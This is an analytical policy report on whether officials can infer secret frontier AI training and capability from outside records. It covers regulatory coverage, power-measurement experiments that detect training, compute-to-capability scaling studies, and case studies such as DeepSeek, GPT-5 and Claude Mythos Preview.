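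It is less clear whether the act covers internal models, because its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The act may well cover a model that an American company uses to help run a service sold in Europe, but probably not one it uses only for research in California. Reports under the act go to Brussels, and US officials have no automatic right to see them.

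The voluntary federal framework is the only one of the four that tests for capability instead of compute. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Capability is closer than compute to what officials want to know, but they can't test a model without access to it.

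Developers may ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, so the framework can cover internal models if the developer cooperates. But the 30-day access period is counted back from the date the developer plans to share the model with other trusted partners, so it can't be set if there is no such plan. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

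The White House has kept the details secret, so they may be stricter or looser than this. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which partners would get early access. In September, Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, its legal basis and the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

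The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in practice. The legal basis for such pressure is doubtful. A Harvard Law Review essay describes export-control law as a strained fit for this use, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute.

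This pressure works mainly on companies that want to sell their models. If a developer keeps its best model for its own research, the government has no release to delay. A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would address that case more directly by requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

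## Experiments that identify training from power measurements

Developers' reports about their own models depend on the developers' honesty, but an electricity reading is harder to falsify if someone else owns the meter. In 2026, three research teams tested whether power measurements, alone or with other readings from the chips, can show that a computer is training a model. All three reported success rates of at least 96%, but one team studied a single chip, another used at most eight chips at a time, and the third simulated a data center.

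### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of a batch of text, and then they all exchange results and update the model before starting on the next batch. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they calculate and much less during the exchange. Because they do this together, the power demand of the whole building rises and falls with each batch.

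A team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia measured these power swings in a real training job (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*). Most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. The length of a cycle depends on the size of the job and can range from less than a second to tens of seconds.

The size of the swings also varies. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI servers, gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. At a real 100-megawatt site in the territory of the Virginia utility Dominion Energy, the swings were only 10 to 15 megawatts.

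Inference for the public has no such shared cycle, because users send requests at irregular times. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power of H100 chips ten times a second at a US national laboratory. They describe inference as short bursts of activity, often with quieter periods while the chips wait for work. A company can also give a model a large batch of work at once, which keeps the chips much busier.

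Dominion found the rhythm at its 100-megawatt site by accident. In July 2025, its engineers noticed power swings on a transmission line just after another line had gone out of service, and suspected that the grid was becoming unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to one data center, whose demand had been rising and falling every 2.5 seconds since before the outage.

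The utility had about a year of detailed measurements from the site. The site's power draw oscillated at 0.7 cycles per second in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 the following summer, but the most common rate was 0.2. Each pattern lasted at least several days. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (November 2026), Mishra, Delaree and colleagues identified the site as an AI training load and tested a method for detecting when its pattern changes. In a three-hour record, the method found the start and end of all five bursts of faster activity.

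These measurements show that the rhythm can reach the grid. But neither Dominion paper compares the power patterns with a log of the site's jobs, so the papers can't show how often it would be correct to infer training from such a pattern.

### Tests on real chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured one Nvidia H200 while it ran known workloads. They clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables and took ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. The chip ran 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. For each model, they made 10 recordings of inference and 30 of training, using three methods of training. They also made 250 recordings of 25 other workloads, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle, bringing the total to 930.

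The classifier first sorted recordings by whether they showed AI work, then sorted the AI work into training and inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Keeping only one reading in 256 lowered accuracy to about 95%, but that still left roughly 38,000 readings a second.

The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters. Power drops because the chip spends much of the update moving data to and from memory. Inference has no such update. The drop occurs even on a single chip, so it is distinct from the regular power swings of a large data center, which occur when chips wait for one another.

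The inference test also differed from a real service because each model processed text repeatedly without writing answers, whereas a public chatbot writes its answers one token at a time. The researchers also made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. In a large job with cycles of tens of seconds, a five-second recording could easily miss the update.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, needed no probe because they used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a data center chip. The training runs included language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

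Using 30 seconds of power readings, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. When the researchers left one type of chip out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that type, accuracy was at least 99%.

A 3% false-alarm rate is a bigger problem when training is rare. If 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, the classifier would, at these rates, catch about 49 of them but also flag about 29 of the other 950 jobs. More than a third of its alarms would then be false.

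The larger problem is that whoever controls the chip's software can change the readings. A cloud provider that controls the software collecting the readings could use the method to better classify its customers' jobs, but a company that owns its chips could send officials invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that in that case their method would need chips with tamper-resistant readings, which they leave others to design.

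Neither experiment included Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic use for much of their computing. Rahman and Tajdari found that training is easier to detect on several chips than on one, because exchanges of data between chips provide extra evidence. They expect the same in larger clusters, but they tested no job on more than eight chips.

### A simulated data center

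Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a case closer to the one officials face, in which a single outside meter measures a whole building's power. They simulated the measurements because they had none from a real site.

For the training runs, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each cycle lasts about a second. Calculation takes up 55–80% of it, and power then falls by about 30%. They let the length of the cycles vary because a single overheated chip or congested network link can delay an entire run.

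In each simulated building, one main job accounted for 90% of the peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either a training run or inference. The detector had to tell which, from five minutes of readings, in four steps:

1. It divides the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
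3. It looks for a strong rhythm that continues from piece to piece, allowing its frequency to change gradually.
4. It gives that rhythm a score and reports training if the score is above a threshold.

The score rewards strength and penalises sudden changes:

score = average strength of the rhythm − penalty for changes in frequency

The researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of the inference simulations would exceed it. The detector identified every training run with a fairly steady rhythm and 96% of those whose rhythm varied the most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency identified 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those whose rhythm varied moderately.

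These results depend on a fast enough meter. Detection worked with two readings a second but fell to 33% with one. Each reading also had to average the power over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, so the cycle nearly disappears from the readings. Some meters filter out fast changes before taking a reading, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

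A test run every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined each day's results into a single test, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The simulation is the main weakness. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, but they could not check it against detailed data from a large site because companies keep those data private. The inference model has less support, since Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and have not compared it with real measurements. If real inference has a steadier rhythm than in this model, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

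Another possible gap is that the most common rhythm in the data from Dominion's site, 0.2 cycles per second, is below the range the detector searches. The detector might still pick up weaker variations at multiples of that frequency, such as 0.4 or 0.6. The researchers could extend the search to lower frequencies, but the detector would then need longer pieces of data.

In all three studies, deliberate disguise lowered detection rates for at least some training runs, and it usually cost the operator extra compute.

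### Similar cycles and smoother power

Workloads other than training can produce a similar regular cycle in power use. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five of these, including an inference service that received requests in regular waves and a repetitive program unrelated to AI. Three classifiers labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time.

Real examples might include testing a model on a long list of questions, or servers that only read users' prompts. A company with a strong unreleased model would probably test it a lot, so officials could mistake work with a finished model for the training of a new one.

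A detector that recognises ordinary training might miss reinforcement learning, since much of it is inference. None of the three studies tested this.

Efforts to protect the grid may make training harder to detect. Large power swings can damage generators, so some utilities limit them. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Southern Company, a US utility group, limits swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. With the power supply described in *EasyRider*, changes that now take milliseconds would take 30 seconds or more. An outside meter might then record almost no rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the chips and the equipment that smooths their power, but if that equipment is inside the server racks, officials would need access to the racks.

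### Bills, surveys and faster meters

The records that agencies usually receive are far too coarse to show any of these patterns. Even a meter that records consumption every 15 minutes combines about 900 one-second cycles into one number.

| Record | Who would normally have it | Readings in 30 days | Shows a once-a-second rhythm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual survey | Statistical agency | Less than one | No |
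| Monthly bill | Utility and customer | 1 | No |
| 15-minute meter | Utility | 2,880 | No |
| Control-room data, one reading a second | Utility or grid operator | 2.6 million | Poorly |
| Slowest adequate meter in the simulation, two readings a second | Whoever installs it | 5.2 million | Yes, in simulation |
| Fast grid recorder, 30 readings a second | Some utilities | 78 million | Yes |

Some utilities already have the equipment for such measurements. In *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, NASPI, a group that works on synchronised grid measurements, notes that utilities have widely installed fast recorders to detect oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 cycles per second. Most of the rhythms in these studies are within that range. Dominion could find the pattern without entering the data center and look back over a year of operation because it had kept the data. Officials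 who obtained such records could do the same.

A grid recorder may cover several customers, and Dominion had to compare several lines and substations to find the source. The recorder also can't always show why a site's power changed. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that a drop in computing work can look the same as a switch to backup power.

Slower control-room data, with one reading a second, could still show Dominion's most common rhythm, which repeats every five seconds. It could also help identify a single training run across several buildings, because their power would rise and fall together. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), standard control-room alarms miss this pattern because they treat each substation separately.

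### What a positive result means

If a detector finds the rhythm and officials can rule out other causes, they can conclude that training is under way at the site. They would learn little from this at a data center that OpenAI or Google is known to use. The finding would be more useful at a large site with an unknown user, where the machines might instead be mining cryptocurrency. Officials could also learn that a secretive company such as Safe Superintelligence had begun training, if they knew which building it was using.

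The rhythm does not show how large the training run is. Fine-tuning an existing model can produce a similar rhythm, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total electricity use is only a weak guide to the amount of calculation. The end of a rhythm does not prove that a model is finished, either. The pattern at Dominion's site changed every few days, and a developer might just have changed how it divided the work among its chips.

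Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their power readings reveal nothing about a company's data or parameters, because companies would be more willing to accept such monitoring. This also means that officials could not use the readings to tell whether a model was learning to write computer viruses or to translate recipes, or whether it was any good at either.

Officials can learn even less about inference from the detectors, which can distinguish it from training but cannot identify its purpose. The detectors would classify a finished model secretly doing research for its developer the same way as a public chatbot.

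## How well training compute predicts capability

Even if officials had an accurate figure for the compute used in a secret training run, they would need a way to convert it into an estimate of what the model can do. Intelligence analysts once had a similar conversion for Soviet uranium.

### The Urals power grid

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for bombs. A gaseous diffusion plant raises that share by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which takes a lot of electricity. American diffusion plants used around 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work, the industry's measure of enrichment, and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200 units. At that rate, a plant drawing 1,000 megawatts all year could produce roughly 18 tonnes. If analysts overestimated the plant's power use by 10%, they would overestimate its output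 by 10% too.

The CIA had difficulty finding out how much power the Soviet plants used because the Soviet Union kept the details of the Urals grid secret. Lowenhaupt (1967), in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how the agency did it. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, showed him a magazine photograph of the grid's control room in Sverdlovsk. A diagram of power stations and transmission lines covered one wall, with tape over the names and meters. Reeves recognised a hydroelectric station from the arrangement of its lines. Over several months he identified the rest, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs from balloons.

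In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his figure was only about 10% too high.

The photographs confirmed the power estimate but not the amount of uranium. The CIA estimated that from the principle that a plant's output is, in Lowenhaupt's words, "directly proportional to the amount of power it consumes". Its analysts could also compare Verkh Neyvinsk with the American plant at Oak Ridge, which used about twice as much power.

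Analysts had to know what a site was for before they could apply the principle. Reeves worked out that a secret complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used as much as 100 megawatts, but he could not tell what it did. The complex turned out to make and store nuclear weapons.

The ratio of electricity to uranium also changed with the technology. In the early 1960s, Soviet engineers started up an industrial centrifuge plant at Verkh Neyvinsk. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion for the same enrichment, so an analyst who kept using the diffusion ratio would have badly underestimated the output.

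AI has no comparable ratio, because two training runs of the same size can produce models of very different ability, and developers change their methods far more often than the Soviet Union changed how it enriched uranium. Training compute is still statistically related to test scores.

### Compute and test scores

The most detailed recent study of that relationship is by three MIT researchers, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated each one's training compute as 6 × N × D, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They adjusted the scores for lucky guesses and fitted this equation:

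ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is zero at a score of 50%. The period term captures improvements that all developers shared, and the developer term captures one company's lasting advantage, such as better data. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

Multiplying training compute by ten adds 0.789 to the log-odds of a correct answer. For a model that scored 50%, this raises the odds from 1 to about 2.2 and the score to 2.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 69%. The 95% interval for the slope gives a score between 60% and 76%.

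The same equation can convert other advantages into scores:

| Advantage | Equivalent increase in compute | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the training compute | 2-fold | 56% |
| Shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5-fold | 67% |
| Ten times the training compute | 10-fold | 69% |
| A developer's efficient models compared with its inefficient ones | 41-fold | 78% |

The last row shows the most serious problem for judging a single model. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, adjusting for compute and release date. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as those at the 10th percentile would have done with 41 times the compute. An official who knew the developer, the release date and the exact amount of training compute could still be unsure whether the model would score 50% or 78%.

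Some of that spread is probably error in the compute figures, and some reflects models that developers built for other purposes. But the sample contains only released models, so it may make compute look like a more reliable predictor of capability than it would be for officials. If a large training run fails, the company may never release the model, but the run still appears in its electricity use and cloud bills.

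Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all 809 models, and 45% among those from major developers. The researchers put compute's share at 80–90% for the best models, but this figure measures something different. They took the top-scoring model in a period and calculated how much each term in the equation contributed to its score. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the earliest period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the latest.

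By the researchers' figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so compute unsurprisingly dominates a comparison between them. Officials are more likely to compare an unreleased model with a rival's best, and those two may differ in compute by only a factor of two or three. Scores also rose less steeply with compute among the larger half of the major developers' models, where ten times the compute raised a score of 50% to only about 61%.

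The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful. OpenAI has not published one, so the researchers used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, equivalent to about 4×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run imply roughly 3×10^26 FLOP at 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation. Even the highest values in both ranges, at 60% utilisation, give less than 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published in late 2025, reported that Epoch AI's Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

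With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would account for about 80% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The researchers calculated more than 100%, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size. When they repeated the study without LifeArchitect.ai estimates, they still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier.

The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. It estimated the score that only the best models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether that limit held for later models.

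An upper limit on capability for a given amount of compute, estimated from older models, held well for later models on four of six tests, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, later models kept exceeding the limit. This approach suits officials because outside records also tend to give an upper limit on compute. But developers have made fast progress in mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check the results of much programming and hacking, so a limit on hacking ability based on last year's models might also be too low.

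### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep getting the same performance from less compute by improving model designs, data and training methods. This is called algorithmic progress, and it affects capability estimates based on compute much as centrifuges affected the CIA's electricity ratio.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. In a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an improvement of about 2.7 times a year. A separate estimate, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware, is 3.2 times a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

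If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in December 2024 would need only about 1.1×10^25 in December 2026. An official who learned that a company had done a 10^25 FLOP training run would therefore need to know when it took place to estimate the model's capability. Models below a legal compute threshold would also become more capable over time unless the threshold is lowered.

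Progress does not follow a steady annual rate. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress over about a year and a half, with nearly all of it arriving by the first half of 2024 and none after that. Their sample leaves out the reasoning models that appeared next. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

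METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis used models from all developers.

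Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Karthik Tadepalli disagrees about the cause in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). He points out that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. In his model, the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so quadrupling research compute with no extra labour would make progress about 1.9 times as fast.

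The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have been later than OpenAI to get the full benefit of reasoning training. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

This disagreement affects what officials could have learned from outside records alone. If Tadepalli is right, they could have seen part of the cause, because Anthropic's contracts and power use reflect its chips for experiments along with all its others. If the cause was better tools or a new training method, the records may have shown nothing unusual.

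### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that its final training run used less compute.

OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using the new reasoning methods could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pre-training, with post-training unchanged.

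OpenAI could have used the same methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and chips than it could spare. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them.

If officials had seen the cloud providers' records for both final runs, they would probably have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model. Financial records would have given a better hint. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and most spending of this kind goes on experiments. An official who assumed the extra money would produce a better model would have been right, but could not have known how much better it would be or that the improvement would come from reasoning.

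GPT-5 was not the only exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. The largest runs often did not produce the best models. Grok 4, for example, had the largest training run of publicly known size, but Transformer reports that it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which had smaller runs.

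Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model of early 2025, was much cheaper to train. Willison quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who says Anthropic told him it cost a few tens of millions of dollars and used less than 10^26 FLOP.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had built it on V3, a model it released a month earlier. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million.

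The figures for DeepSeek's V3 are at least consistent with one another. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of what the chips could have done at their peak 16-bit speed, a normal level of utilisation.

Llama 3.1 took nearly 12 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, yet V3 scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro (75.9% against 73.3%). Based on the average slope in the MIT study, a model with V3's compute and Llama 3.1's efficiency would have scored in the mid-50s.

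However, DeepSeek was not exceptionally efficient across all its models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while their results for Meta imply a factor of nearly five. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither covers reasoning models such as R1.

Much of the public argument was about whether the $5.6 million figure was believable. DeepSeek had said it left out earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Some critics suspected that it had H100s, which US export rules barred it from buying, though Nvidia said DeepSeek's computing complied with the rules.

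DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis were partly talking about different things, the chips used for one training run and the chips the company had in total. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for V3, and the run would have taken about 57 days. If SemiAnalysis was right that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, the run used about 4% of them. A good record of the company's total chip purchases would then have marked it out as a serious competitor, even though V3's training run was small.

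Outsiders would have had almost no chance of spotting the run itself. Koopmanschap and Barten think most sites above 10 megawatts can be found, but the 2,048 chips needed only about 2 megawatts of IT power. An American company could do the same work on about 1% of the capacity at Google's Omaha site.

DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3. R1 scored 80% on the 2024 edition of a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, up from 39% for V3, partly because R1 does much more calculation before it answers. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, some of the compute behind DeepSeek's results was OpenAI's and would not have appeared in any record of DeepSeek's chips.

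### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and restricted it to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into an index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

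Most of those tests measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw in software. Evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the heavily checked program curl, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

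Outsiders don't know how much compute Anthropic used to train the model. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total supply, which would be roughly in line with the long-run growth of the largest training runs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the forecaster Benjamin Todd thought the jump in capability might have come from an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

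Even if the guess of 10^27 is right, outside records would not have distinguished Anthropic from its competitors. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At 35% utilisation and 8-bit speed, those chips could perform 10^27 operations in two weeks. SpaceXAI, the developer with the least compute of the five in Epoch AI's estimates, would have needed less than four weeks. All five could have trained a model with that much compute over the winter, and power readings and chip-purchase records would not have shown that one company's model would be unusually good at hacking.

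On the public evidence, officials learned about Mythos from Anthropic, though they may also have had secret sources. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on March 29, about nine days before the announcement, that the company was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post, which described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

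Direct testing confirmed much of what Anthropic had said. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Test results also depend on when a model is tested. Some outsiders had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and Epoch AI found the version released in April much stronger. An official who saw only the early results would have underestimated the finished model, and its total training compute might have changed little between the two versions.

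### ARC-AGI-3 and the time it takes to build

A large AI data center usually takes one to several years to build. Work on the Stargate campus in Abilene, for example, began in June 2024, more than two years before its last buildings were due to open. Construction can be faster when a company starts with an existing building, as xAI did when it fitted out a Memphis factory for Colossus 1 in about four months. Still, officials who follow permits and satellite images will often have a year or more of warning that a company's compute will grow.

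Capability can change much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments, where a model gets no instructions and must work out the goal by trial and error. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that people could solve all the environments while leading AI models scored under 1%. By July 24, Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

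In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap of almost 30 points came from the setup, not from further training.

The rise from under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 took about eight months. If compute for the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would have grown only about 2.5- to 3-fold in that time. On MMLU-Pro, that much extra compute would raise a score of 50% to about 59%, based on the average slope. ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of test and its scores may rise faster with compute, but developers must also have improved their methods, and they had a new target to work towards.

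A jump in score from 1% to 70% can exaggerate how much a model has improved, because a small gain in ability may let it solve many similar tasks at once. Officials would face the same problem with any ability that has a practical threshold, such as completing a cyberattack without human help. With the permits for the data centers that OpenAI used in November, they could have estimated when the chips would arrive, but not when a model would cross that threshold.

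## The objection that a trained model is cheap to run

When a model does cross such a threshold, its developer can use it on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. The most serious objection to judging AI capability from outside records starts from this fact. It has four premises:

1. Training fixes much of what a model can do.
2. Each running copy of the model needs little compute.
3. A few copies can achieve something important.
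4. Outside records cannot pick out such a small load.

If all four are true, officials could watch every large data center in the country and still miss the most important use of an unreleased model. A company might train the model, have a few dozen copies search for software flaws, and keep drawing as much electricity as before.

### Training and running the same model

Consider a hypothetical model with 10^12 active parameters and 10^14 tokens of training text. Training it takes 6×10^26 FLOP by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, slightly more than Grok 4's training took. About 100,000 H100-equivalents could train it in 100 days at 8-bit speed and 35% utilisation. If each chip uses 1.2 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, the cluster draws about 120 megawatts.

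The developer then runs a thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when a model writes one token after another, so the utilisation here is only 10%:

chips = 2 × 10^12 × 1,000 × 50 ÷ (1.979×10^15 × 0.10) ≈ 500

Those 500 chips draw about 0.6 megawatts, or 0.5% of what the training cluster draws. The share is small because a thousand copies running for 100 days would produce only about 0.4% as many tokens as the model processed in training, and each token takes a third as much arithmetic. If the chips ran at the same utilisation as in training, the share would be about 0.14%.

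Changing the assumptions tenfold gives these results:

| Change | Chips to train | Chips to run | Power to run | Running as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 500 | 0.6 MW | 0.5% |
| 10,000 copies | 100,000 | 5,000 | 6 MW | 5% |
| 100 copies | 100,000 | 50 | 0.06 MW | 0.05% |
| 1% utilisation when running | 100,000 | 5,000 | 6 MW | 5% |
| Ten times the active parameters | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 6 MW | 0.5% |
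| A tenth of the active parameters | 10,000 | 50 | 0.06 MW | 0.5% |
| 10,000 copies at 1% utilisation | 100,000 | 50,000 | 60 MW | 50% |

A bigger model takes more compute to run, but this compute stays the same as a share of training compute because the number of parameters appears in both formulas. Running the model would stand out next to training it only if two unfavourable changes happened at once.

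The example leaves out the memory the model needs and the tokens its copies read. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up a terabyte of memory, so even one copy needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Many copies can share those chips, so the memory requirement matters only for very small jobs. An agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) may read far more tokens than it writes, and reading a token for the first time takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If each copy read nine new tokens for every one it wrote, the total could rise up to tenfold. The real increase would probably be smaller because chips process incoming text more efficiently.

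### How much training settles

A model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, but its performance also depends on how much computation it does before answering. When Epoch AI compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with the earlier GPT-4o on three tests of science and mathematics, reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training would. The gain came partly from extra training in how to reason and partly from longer reasoning on each question, so it doesn't measure the effect of inference alone.

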